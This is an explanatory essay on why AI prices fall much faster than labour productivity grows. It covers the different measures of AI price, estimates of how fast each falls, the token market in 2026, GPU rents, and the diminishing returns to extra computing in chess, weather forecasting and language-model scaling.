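# Falling AI Prices and Productivity Growth: Why One Is So Much Faster Than the Other

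## What is falling so fast, and what is productivity?

Labour productivity is the quantity of goods and services workers produce per hour. In the United States it has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a period that includes the arrival of the mainframe, the personal computer and the internet. Computing improved much faster. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, amounts to growth of roughly 40% a year, according to the essay *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*. The more recent trend in artificial intelligence (AI) is steeper still. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the cost of achieving a given test score with a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, falls five- to tenfold every year.

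AI, an input to office work, gets several times cheaper each year, while output per hour grows by about 2%. That gap is partly a real puzzle about how economies work and partly a result of loose wording, because people use "the price of AI" to mean at least four different things and "productivity" to mean two.

### Four prices

The most basic AI price is the price per FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers, and a language model performs an enormous number of them for every word it writes. Chips make up much of the cost. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, so the chip cost of a FLOP falls by about a third each year. Few products get cheaper that quickly, though other AI prices fall faster.

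Customers usually buy tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word, rather than buying FLOP directly. AI companies quote prices per million tokens and charge more for the text a model produces (output) than for the text it is given (input). The price per token can fall faster than the price per FLOP because engineers reduce the FLOP needed per token and competition lowers profit margins. In 2023, OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4. By March 2026, its much stronger GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 and $14.

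Those figures come from *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also shows that a model's token price is a poor guide to the final bill. The researchers ran eight models through nine sets of tasks and compared list prices with what they paid. In 21.8% of 252 pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more. The main cause was "thinking tokens", the working-out that a model writes before its answer, which the customer pays for. On one competition maths problem, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 reached the same correct answer in much the same way, but Gemini used about 25 times as many thinking tokens. It cost 2.5 times as much, even though its list price was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's. Chen and colleagues compare this to hourly billing, where a worker with a higher rate can cost less overall by finishing sooner.

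The same model at the same token price can produce very different bills. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists OpenAI's September 2026 model at $10 and $50 per million tokens, with an average cost per test task of $1.42 at the lowest effort setting and $6.24 at the highest. The kind of job matters far more than the effort setting. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents, which work through a software project in many steps, used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single reasoning question.

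Measuring the price of a fixed level of performance avoids this problem. The analyst picks a score and finds the lowest total cost of reaching it at each date, counting all the tokens used. Economists call the result a quality-adjusted price. It can fall even when the price per token rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to get about 27% of them right in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used only about 5 million to do the same in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold rather than eight- or ninefold.

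The cost of a fixed level of AI ability falls over time. Epoch AI imagines a first AI system able to replicate the web interface of a complex economic model, at a cost of $50,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. But Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, *rises* between three- and eighteenfold a year, because the newest models are bigger and reason at greater length. A firm that always buys the best model may therefore never see its bill go down.

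Employers care about the price of a finished piece of work. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) takes a first step towards measuring it by dividing the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs 10 cents and works one time in four, a correct answer costs 40 cents on average. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite, so cheaper tokens don't help and the customer hires an expert instead.

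That formula takes for granted that somebody can tell a right answer from a wrong one for free. In most jobs checking takes time, and the time costs a lot more than the tokens. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a test that OpenAI built from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations, did the sum with checking included. On average an expert needed 404 minutes for a task, worth $361 in wages. GPT-5 produced its version for 474 times less, or about 76 cents. But an expert then spent 109 minutes, worth $86, reviewing it, and graders preferred the model's version to the human one only 39% of the time. Suppose the expert tries the model once and does the job from scratch whenever the result falls short. The expected cost is then

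$0.76 + $86 + (0.61 × $361) ≈ $307,

which is 1.18 times cheaper than working without the model. Trying again and again until something passes gets the saving to 1.63 times. If OpenAI gave the model away, the $307 would become $306.

The numbers are dated, since GPT-5 is a 2025 model and the win rate had been rising with each OpenAI release. They are also rough. The calculation counts a usable but slightly worse deliverable as a failure and ignores the time managers spend reviewing human work, which both make the model look worse than it is. It also leaves out the cost of a disastrous mistake, which makes the model look better. Still, it is fairly clear that the win rate matters much more than the token price. With a win rate of 80% and the same review time, the cost would drop to about $159, while a further fall in the token price would barely change it.

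### Output per hour, and output per everything

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates labour productivity by dividing real output, meaning output adjusted for inflation, by hours worked. It gives the example of Beth, who runs a one-woman firm. She works 100 hours a year and makes 300 birdhouses, so her labour productivity is 3 birdhouses per hour. She then finds a way to make fewer cuts in the wood and makes 500, or 5 per hour, an increase of 67%. The next year she buys a table saw and makes 800, or 8 per hour, a further increase of 60%.

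Labour productivity doesn't distinguish between those two improvements, although the better method took no extra inputs and the saw cost money. Total factor productivity (TFP) does, because it divides output by all the inputs combined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates the difference with three firms that dig trenches. Alice employs ten people with shovels. Bob and Carlos each have two employees and an excavator, which costs as much as eight more employees.

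| Firm | Workers | Excavator, in workers' pay | Miles dug per day | Miles per worker | Miles per unit of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bob | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Carlos | 2 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Bob's labour productivity is five times Alice's, but his TFP is the same, because he has only swapped spending on wages for spending on a machine. Carlos gets 50% more output from the same inputs. TFP measures that difference but doesn't identify its cause, which might be better scheduling or a better-trained crew.

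For a whole economy the two measures fit together in one approximate equation:

growth in labour productivity ≈ growth in TFP + (capital's cost share × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's cost share × growth in workers' skills).

Capital includes equipment, buildings and software, and an input's cost share is its fraction of total costs. Suppose capital accounts for 40% of a firm's costs, capital per hour grows by 4%, skills stay the same and output per hour grows by 3%. Capital then contributes 1.6 percentage points of that growth (40% of 4%), and the remaining 1.4 points are TFP growth. Because TFP growth is always calculated as a remainder, it includes the effects of economies of scale and better management as well as new technology.

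Cheap computing can raise labour productivity through either term. A company that gives each worker more computing power adds to capital per hour, and one that finds a better way of working with what it has adds to TFP. The price itself is not part of the ratio of output to hours. If a translation agency pays 90% less for tokens and changes nothing else, it translates the same number of pages in the same hours, and its labour productivity stays the same. The saving raises productivity only if the agency uses it to produce more per hour.

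### Rates, doublings and straight lines

The rest of the economy can grow exponentially too, though people often describe only AI that way. Anything that grows by a constant percentage grows exponentially. At 2% a year, 100 becomes 102, then 104.04, and each year's gain is a little larger than the last. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth rate), where ln is the natural logarithm, so growth of 2% a year takes 35 years to double the starting amount. A price that falls tenfold a year halves every ln 2 ÷ ln 10 = 0.30 years, or about 3.6 months.

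The comparison is easier to see on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100, and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Output per hour and the price of AI performance both form roughly straight lines, the first rising gently and the second falling steeply. At 2% a year, productivity takes about 116 years to rise tenfold, while the price falls tenfold in one year.

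The same trend can look quite different depending on the units. Epoch AI gives the same chip figure as growth of 49% a year, a doubling every 1.7 years and 0.17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Percentages make large price falls hard to compare. Falls of 90%, 99% and 99.9% look similar, but each leaves a price one-tenth as high as the one before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports quarterly productivity growth as if it continued for a full year, so the 4.9% for the third quarter of 2026 means that output per hour rose by about 1.2% in those three months.

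### From cheaper computing to output per hour

A fall in the price of computing raises productivity only through a series of steps, and the gain can shrink at any of them. People have to use more computing because it is cheaper. The extra computing has to give better results on tasks, and those results have to make the tasks cheaper to complete. The cheaper tasks then have to let the economy produce more per hour.

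Lower prices appear to increase use a lot. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has dropped by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. When spending rises while the price falls, use must be growing faster than the price is falling. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

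Computing has diminishing returns, meaning that each equal addition of computing improves results by less than the one before. Over much of their range, test scores rise with the logarithm of the computing a model uses to answer. Going from 1 unit of computing to 10 might add five points, and going from 10 to 100 might add another five. The first five points would take 9 extra units and the next five would take 90.

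The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), shows the effect in dollars. He uses a chart from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, counted in the time a human would need. When people do the work, an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job. For each AI model, the curve flattens as extra spending adds less and less to the length of task it can complete. Ord estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost about $0.40 per human-hour of work at its most economical point and $13 by the time extra spending had almost stopped helping. These figures are probably too high, because he divides the budget needed for the longest tasks a model passes by the length of a more typical one. The flattening does not depend on that calculation, but it applies only within a single model, and a newer model starts on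 a new curve.

A different limit applies when going from tasks to the whole economy, and it would remain even if there were no diminishing returns. Everything AI does not do becomes a bottleneck, a part of the process that got no cheaper and that limits total output. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* gives a bound from a standard model, in which fully automating an industry that makes up a fraction x of the economy can multiply total output by at most 1/(1 − x). Software is about 2% of the US economy, so even if AI did all software work perfectly and for free, output would rise by at most roughly 2%. For all cognitive labour, at a guess 30% of the economy, the maximum gain is a little over 40%. AI could exceed this bound if it came up with new ideas for other industries.

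Public debate confuses these two limits, perhaps because both lead to the complaint that much more computing has produced little, but the evidence for each is different. A flattening curve of test scores is evidence about models, and a better algorithm can shift it. If output per hour grows slowly while test scores rise quickly, that suggests the limit lies in checking, reorganisation and the work that AI does not touch, and a cheaper model may do little about any of those. A small gain in score can still be valuable. In the GDPval calculation, reviewing and redoing the model's work make up nearly the whole cost, so a somewhat better model could save more than any further cut in token prices if it meant experts seldom had to start over.

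## How fast is the price of AI falling?

Published estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from about 1.2-fold to 900-fold a year, mostly because analysts hold different things constant. Some track the cost of reaching a given test score, others track the list prices of models in a given price bracket, and the 2026 market indexes track whatever mix of tokens customers bought.

### The cost of a fixed test score

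Gundlach and colleagues based their estimate of a five- to tenfold yearly fall in price on the cost of running models on three benchmarks, or standard tests: GPQA-Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of AIME (a US school mathematics competition) and SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software that the model has to fix). They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on each test by the lowest price per token that any provider charged. The prices came from archived web pages dating from April 2024 to November 2025.

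Over that period models became cheaper to run at a given score, and they also got better, so a plain comparison of costs over time mixes two changes. A regression can separate them. It finds the values of a, b and c that best fit

log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time.

Here b measures how much more a higher score costs, and c measures how fast the cost changes among models with the same score. The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, going from 88% to 95% is the same improvement as going from 50% to 73%, and the two steps are roughly equally hard in practice. If c is −1.67, the cost of a given score falls by a factor of 5.3 (e^1.67) each year.

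For their main results, Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since few customers would have reason to buy it.

| Benchmark | Data points | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
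| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

A factor below 1 means a rising price, so the SWE-bench data are compatible with a 32-fold yearly fall, no change, or even a rise of almost half each year. This is unfortunate because most of the money goes to software. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the business AI spending that *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) could assign to a department in October 2026. The other two intervals are probably a bit too narrow, because the researchers counted each change in a model's price as a new data point, and several prices for one model carry less information than the same number of separate models.

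How fast the price falls also depends a lot on how good a model the customer needs. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA-Diamond score and fitted a trend to each group, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. A job that costs $100 would cost about $3 a year later at the faster rate and $59 at the slower one. They suggest that stronger models may have gained more from distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one, and from designs that use only part of the model for each token. A weak model that already costs a few cents per million tokens may also have less room to get cheaper.

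### Why Epoch AI's estimates are so much higher

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that prices were falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. It took a score that was a record when a model first reached it, then tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could match it. Matching GPT-4 on GPQA-Diamond cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored higher for $0.12. Those two prices imply a fall of about 27-fold a year, while the trend line through all six points in the series gives 40-fold.

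The 900-fold figure is based on less data. It appears to come from the series for matching GPT-4o on the same test, which contains four models released over seven months, at $7.50, $6.00, $2.19 and $0.12. The price fell 62-fold over those seven months, and the figure reaches roughly 900-fold only because the regression extends that pace to a full year.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their numbers are lower than Epoch AI's. They count every token a model uses, while Epoch AI compared prices per token and left out reasoning models, which use thinking tokens. Their data starts in April 2024, so it misses what may have been an unusually fast early stage. They also have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

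The idea of a fast early stage doesn't fit Epoch AI's data very well. When its researchers excluded data from before January 2024, the median rate of price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Token counts don't seem to account for much of the gap either. The researchers compared six of their trends with the full cost of running the test, and the largest difference was 200-fold against 400-fold.

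A more likely cause is where each series begins. Epoch AI's begin when a model first sets a performance record, which is when that level of performance is most expensive. The main regression in *The Price of Progress* averages over strong and weak models, and its 31-fold figure for the strongest group is fairly close to Epoch AI's median. Both sets of numbers could be about right for different customers. Something that only the best model could do last year may well get 30 to 50 times cheaper in the next year, while something that an old, weak model already does well enough gets cheaper much more slowly.

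Both approaches treat equal scores as equal ability, which probably overstates the ability of newer, cheaper models. Epoch AI warns that developers sometimes train on benchmark questions by accident, or use what they know about a benchmark to guide training, and that this seems to have become more common since 2024. A small model that matches GPT-4 on a test may still be worse at the work a customer wants done.

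### What made a given score cheaper

The price of AI can fall because a model needs fewer arithmetic steps, because each step costs less, or because the seller takes a smaller profit. Gundlach and colleagues separate these causes using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the chips cost. The price of these models should therefore follow technology fairly closely.

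Among open-weight models, the cost of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing by 1.43 gives their estimates of algorithmic progress, 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold a year, which mean that the same result takes about a third as many operations as the year before. Algorithmic progress here includes better training data. One big contributor is the mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a small part of the model. According to Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token.

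Whatever separates the trend for all models from the trend for open-weight ones gives a rough measure of shrinking profit margins. It comes to a factor of 1.15 on GPQA-Diamond, so the whole fall there breaks down as

3.2 (algorithms) × 1.43 (hardware) × 1.15 (competition) ≈ 5.3.

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 70% of the fall, hardware for 21% and competition for 9%. On AIME, the competition factor is 2.5, or 37% of the fall. The competition share is whatever is left over after the other two, so it also includes anything else that sets closed models apart, such as better methods that their developers keep secret.

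The hardware figure is a little uncertain. The source that Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that performance per dollar *rises* by 30% a year, which is a 23% fall in cost, and Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% growth is a 33% fall. Either one moves the algorithmic estimate for GPQA-Diamond only to 3.5 or 3.1. Hardware also gets cheaper in jumps, so a yearly average can be quite wrong for any particular year. Epoch AI found almost no improvement in performance per dollar through mid-2024, and then a rough doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

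The choice of models is a bigger worry. If the regression includes every open-weight model, even those already outclassed on release, the cost of a given GPQA-Diamond score falls only 1.2-fold a year, and adjusting for hardware leaves no algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers optimise many models for other things, such as speed. That seems reasonable, and customers can ignore outclassed models anyway. Still, the threefold figure describes the best available choices rather than the typical new model.

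Du finds a more lopsided split, with hardware contributing nothing to the fall in token prices (−0.9%) and a residual accounting for all of it. Du interprets the residual as better software and model design. But a residual calculated from prices also includes any cut in profit margins, so it can't show how much of the fall came from technology.

### Prices by tier

The slowest estimates come from grouping models by price. Du collected 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted the models into three tiers: economy (under $0.50 per million input tokens), mid ($0.50 to $5) and flagship (over $5). Du estimated that prices took 1.10 years to halve for economy models, 1.55 years for mid-tier models and 3.59 years for flagships. Those are yearly falls of 47%, 36% and 18%, all much smaller than a fivefold fall (80%).

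The trends fit the data badly. Time accounts for 19% of the variation in economy prices, 31% in mid-tier prices and only 3% in flagship prices, so there is hardly any flagship trend. The method also misses much of the fall in prices. If tiers are defined by price, a level of performance that gets much cheaper moves down a tier, and its fall drops out of the trend for the tier it left. In Du's longest comparison, GPT-3 cost $60 per million input tokens in June 2020 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model, cost $0.10 in February 2025. That is a 600-fold fall, or about fourfold a year, while even the economy tier's half-life implies a fall of less than twofold a year.

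The half-lives are still useful for guessing what a company will pay if it keeps buying from the same part of the price list. The company's price per token falls slowly, and it gets most of the improvement through better models.

### Why the best model keeps getting more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues use a simple example to explain how the cost of running frontier models can rise 3- to 18-fold a year while any fixed score gets cheaper. Suppose the price of computing for AI falls tenfold in a year, but raising the top score by one percentage point takes 100 times as much computing. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one did. Continuing the example for another year, and starting from $10 for a score of 80%, gives this:

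| Score | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| 81% | not yet possible | $100 | $10 |
| 82% | not yet possible | not yet possible | $1,000 |

The price of each score in the table falls tenfold every year, but the price of the best available score rises from $10 to $100 to $1,000. By the third year, a customer who is happy with 80% pays a hundredth of the original price, while one who insists on the best score pays a hundred times as much as in the first year.

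Actual bills can be large, as when OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The range of 3- to 18-fold is rough because few models ever hold a record. The samples contain seven record-holders for GPQA-Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks.

Some of what looks like technical progress is higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores rose over time, first ignoring cost and then comparing models at equal cost. Among the models worth buying, GPQA-Diamond scores rose by 1.30 logits a year, enough to go from 50% to 79%. At equal cost they rose by 0.68, enough to go from 50% to 66%, so about half of the yearly improvement came with higher spending per question. Comparing at equal cost lowered the yearly gain much less for AIME (from 2.6 to 2.2) and SWE-bench (from 1.1 to 0.89). The researchers think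 this may be because those two tests gained more from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that improves a model without directly making it more expensive to run.

By 2026 there were signs that customers would not keep paying ever higher prices for the best models. Anthropic's Fable 5 was then the best model on the market, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* put its price at roughly $10 per million tokens, twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, concluded that the extra performance was not worth the money to most firms and that Fable 5's price had reached the limit of what they would pay.

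### Token prices in 2026

Ramp also calculates what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic per million tokens, after discounts and across all the models they use. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that this effective price fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reported that by late October it had fallen 48% from a revised peak of $1.22 in February. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, then found a further drop of 21% over the month to 11 November.

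A broader measure, Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, fell by a similar amount, from $2.07 in late May to less than $1 in October, Phillips reports. The index is a daily average across the makers of frontier models and the providers of open-weight ones. On OpenRouter, a platform where developers use many companies' models, the average price per token fell 83% between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026).

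Part of the fall in prices came from a price war. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80% after launching it, and that Anthropic announced its own cuts in August. Between 1 August and early September, the average price businesses paid fell 38% at OpenAI, to $0.48, and 22% at Anthropic, to $0.90.

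None of these indexes follows a fixed product, so an average can fall without any company cutting a price. A firm that splits its tokens evenly between a $2 model and a $0.50 model pays an average of $1.25. If it shifts to using the cheaper model for 80% of its tokens, the average drops to $0.80, a fall of 36%, though neither model's price has changed.

Businesses traded down to cheaper models in 2026. Some set company-wide defaults that steered employees away from the best models, and frontier models' share of tokens dropped from 53% at its peak in August to 45% in early September, according to Ramp. Kharazian's figures show that frontier models accounted for about 68% of spending in September, so they must have cost around 2.6 times as much per token as the rest. At that ratio, the drop from 53% to 45% lowers the average price by about 7%. The token and spending shares may not cover exactly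 the same firms or weeks, but 7% is much smaller than the price declines Ramp recorded at OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the decline in those weeks probably came from price cuts, caching, and customers switching models within the frontier and non-frontier groups.

Caching stores text that a model has already processed, so the model doesn't have to process it again. An AI agent working through a long job sends the same instructions and files to the model at every step, and providers charge much less for these cached tokens. Chris Clark of OpenRouter told Phillips that longer agent sessions were helping to pull the average price down. An agent that reads the same file fifty times can still run up a large bill, even at the lower price per token. Caching and usage patterns may also explain why, in Ramp's list of effective prices for April 2026, businesses paid $2.31 per million tokens for the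 old GPT-4o and only $1.42 for the much stronger GPT-5.5.

The measured price also depends on how an index weights models. On 22 October, when Silicon Data's index had just fallen below $1, The Grid's *Basket Unit Cost* stood at $5.11, up 8.9% in a week. It covers the most-used models on OpenRouter, uses list prices with no allowance for caching, and weights each model by how much customers spend on it. An expensive model that accounts for most of the spending therefore dominates the index, even if most tokens go to cheap models. The Grid also publishes total spending and total tokens, and dividing the first by the second for that day gives about $1.14 per million tokens.

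The two companies' indexes also cover different customers, which may be why their economists disagree about the cause of the fall. Steve Hou of Silicon Data attributes it partly to a shift to open-weight models. Ramp's index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would miss such a shift. But Ramp's wider spending data suggest that just 3.6% of the businesses it tracks use open-source models.

### Cheaper tokens from more expensive chips

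While tokens got cheaper, the graphics processing units (GPUs) that most AI models run on got more expensive to rent. According to Silicon Data figures published in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, renting Nvidia's B200 chip without a long contract cost 28% more in November 2026 than in May. The price rose 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts. Rents for older chips rose less.

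A B200 does the same amount of computing per hour whatever it costs to rent, so its price per FLOP rose with the rent. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that chips give more performance per dollar every year, because that finding measures the gains from moving to new generations of chips. The rent for an existing chip depends on how scarce it is that month.

Rental prices are also uncertain. In mid-October, one index of actual transactions put the older H100 chip at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply and falling rents, so the rise may have been uneven or short-lived.

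The opposite movements help to show where the fall in token prices came from. The price of a token is roughly

(GPU rent per hour ÷ tokens produced per GPU-hour) × markup,

where the markup covers profit and every other cost. Suppose that over half a year rents rise 28% and the average token price halves. Tokens per GPU-hour, divided by the markup, must then have grown by a factor of 1.28 ÷ 0.5, or about 2.6. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated for 2024 and 2025, they would supply a factor of about 1.7 in six months. The remaining factor of 1.5 would have to come from customers moving to smaller models, from caching, or from thinner margins.

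This is only a rough guide. Large AI companies own many of their chips or rent them on long contracts, so short-term rents overstate how much their costs rose. Algorithms may also have improved faster in 2026 than before. Still, a good part of the 2026 price fall probably did not come from better technology. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) goes further and argues that AI companies charge less than their service costs to provide, and that the gap is widening.

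Earlier prices suggest that margins on new kinds of model can be very large at first. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, its first full reasoning model, and DeepSeek then offered a competing model, R1, at $0.55. Du takes this as proof that the high price reflected market power, because nobody could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were expensive to produce. It isn't quite proof, since DeepSeek may have had a cheaper design or accepted losses to win customers, and neither would show what o1 cost OpenAI to run. But it is hard to explain by technology alone how a competitor could charge 96% less within months.

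A price cut saves customers the same amount whatever its cause, but only some cuts reflect a gain in productivity. When a better algorithm halves the computing needed per token, the same chips and electricity can produce twice as many tokens, so productivity rises. When OpenAI halves its price to take business from Anthropic, the same chips produce the same number of tokens, and the customers' saving is money that OpenAI no longer earns. That kind of cut can still encourage people to use AI more, but it can't continue for long, because no company can keep selling tokens for less than they cost to produce.

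## How much better do results get when computing grows tenfold?

Each tenfold rise in computing adds about the same number of points to AI test scores. This logarithmic pattern is older than language models, and held for decades in chess programs and weather forecasts.

### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compiles decades of records from five fields that use a lot of computing. It measures computing by the number of operations the machines could perform, whereas most earlier studies used the amount firms spent on them. This matters a lot because a dollar buys far more operations every year.

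They start from a production function, the equation economists use to relate output to inputs:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × IT^γ

Y is output, L is labour, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, IT is computing power, and A covers everything else, including better methods. The exponent γ (gamma) sets how strongly output responds to computing. Ten times the computing would give ten times the output if γ were 1, but only 12% more if γ were 0.05. Even this small exponent can produce steady growth if computing grows fast enough. For example, computing that grows 50% a year raises output by about 2% a year.

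| Field | Measure | Data points | Gain per tenfold rise in computing | Variation explained by computing | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 88% | 0.05 |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 49% | 0.05 |
| Weather | Error of three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 0.04 |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% | 0.04 |
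| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% | 0.11 |

In Elo, the rating system for chess players, a player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80% in a match. Chess programs gained 242 points when their computing grew from 1 million to 10 million positions a second, and they needed 100 million to gain another 242. Progress over time still looked steady because the computing they used grew by 38% a year.

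The way these programs work explains much of the pattern. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves. If each player has 10 options per turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means checking a million, so looking two moves further takes a hundred times as much computing. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving their size in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing.

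NOAA, the US agency responsible for weather forecasts, cut the average error of its three-day temperature forecasts from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, or by about 1.5% a year. Thompson and colleagues estimate that its computing power grew by about 50% a year. At that rate, it rose roughly a hundred-million-fold over those 45 years.

The paper presents its linear gains as a departure from economic theory, which usually assumes a power law like the equation above. Its data can't really settle which form is right, because the power-law regressions explain about as much of the variation as the linear ones. With exponents this small, the two curves look much alike, and both imply steeply diminishing returns.

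Thompson and colleagues also compare their exponents with those for physical capital in whole economies, which range from 0.25 to 0.4. That comparison is shaky for chess and Go because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not affect any game, but it would shrink the exponent.

### Did the computing cause the gains?

Two quantities that both rise for decades will correlate whether or not one causes the other, so Thompson and colleagues rely mainly on engineering tests to show that computing causes the improvement. NOAA's staff, for example, can let a calculation run for two hours instead of the usual limit of one and see whether the forecast improves. They use results like these to justify buying faster machines. Owners in all five fields also paid far more for computing over time, which they would have had little reason to do if it didn't help.

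The chess figure has some independent support. The engineers who planned Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, expected 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed.

The statistical evidence is weaker. In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues test whether results improved more when computing rose more, comparing changes instead of levels. The estimate for Go drops only from 246 points to 209, but BP's halves to 22 percentage points. The chess estimate drops to 93 points, and computing explains just 3% of the variation. Among the weather forecasts, only the three-day one still shows a clear effect. The researchers note that this test picks up only immediate gains, while programmers may need years to make full use of new hardware. That's a fair defence, but it also means some of the gain came from new software.

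Software matters a lot in chess. According to a study that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing. Yet in Thompson and colleagues' own chess regression, computing accounts for all but 12% of the variation. Algorithms and hardware improved over the same decades, so the regression attributes much of the gain from better algorithms to computing.

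Protein folding offers a cleaner test. The main estimate uses just five programs, because hardly any of the roughly 200 papers the researchers checked reported their computing use. The Rosetta@home project, which runs on volunteers' computers, kept its program the same while adding computing. According to the regression table, each tenfold increase improved the match by 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than one point out of 100. The paper's text reports these gains as 3% to 8%, but the margins of error in the table fit the smaller numbers. If the table is right, most of the 6.7-point gain came from new methods that needed more computing, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, and more computing alone would have achieved little.

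The BP figure is the hardest to believe. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four oil companies but dropped three for lack of good data. They estimate that, with computing held fixed, the drilling success rate would have fallen 14 percentage points a year as companies used up the easy sites. BP's computing grew 70% a year, which by their estimate added back about 10 points a year. These estimates imply that BP's success rate fell about 4 points a year, or some 80 points over two decades. Computing grew so steadily that the regression probably can't separate its effect from the passage of time.

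### Training language models

Language models have their own version of the pattern. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge collection of text, and its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as developers use more computing. In the simplest form,

loss = a × C^(−b),

where C is the computing used in training and a and b are constants. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the computing then cuts the loss by 11%, and a thousand times cuts it by 29%. Cutting it in half takes about a million times as much. In practice there is also a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

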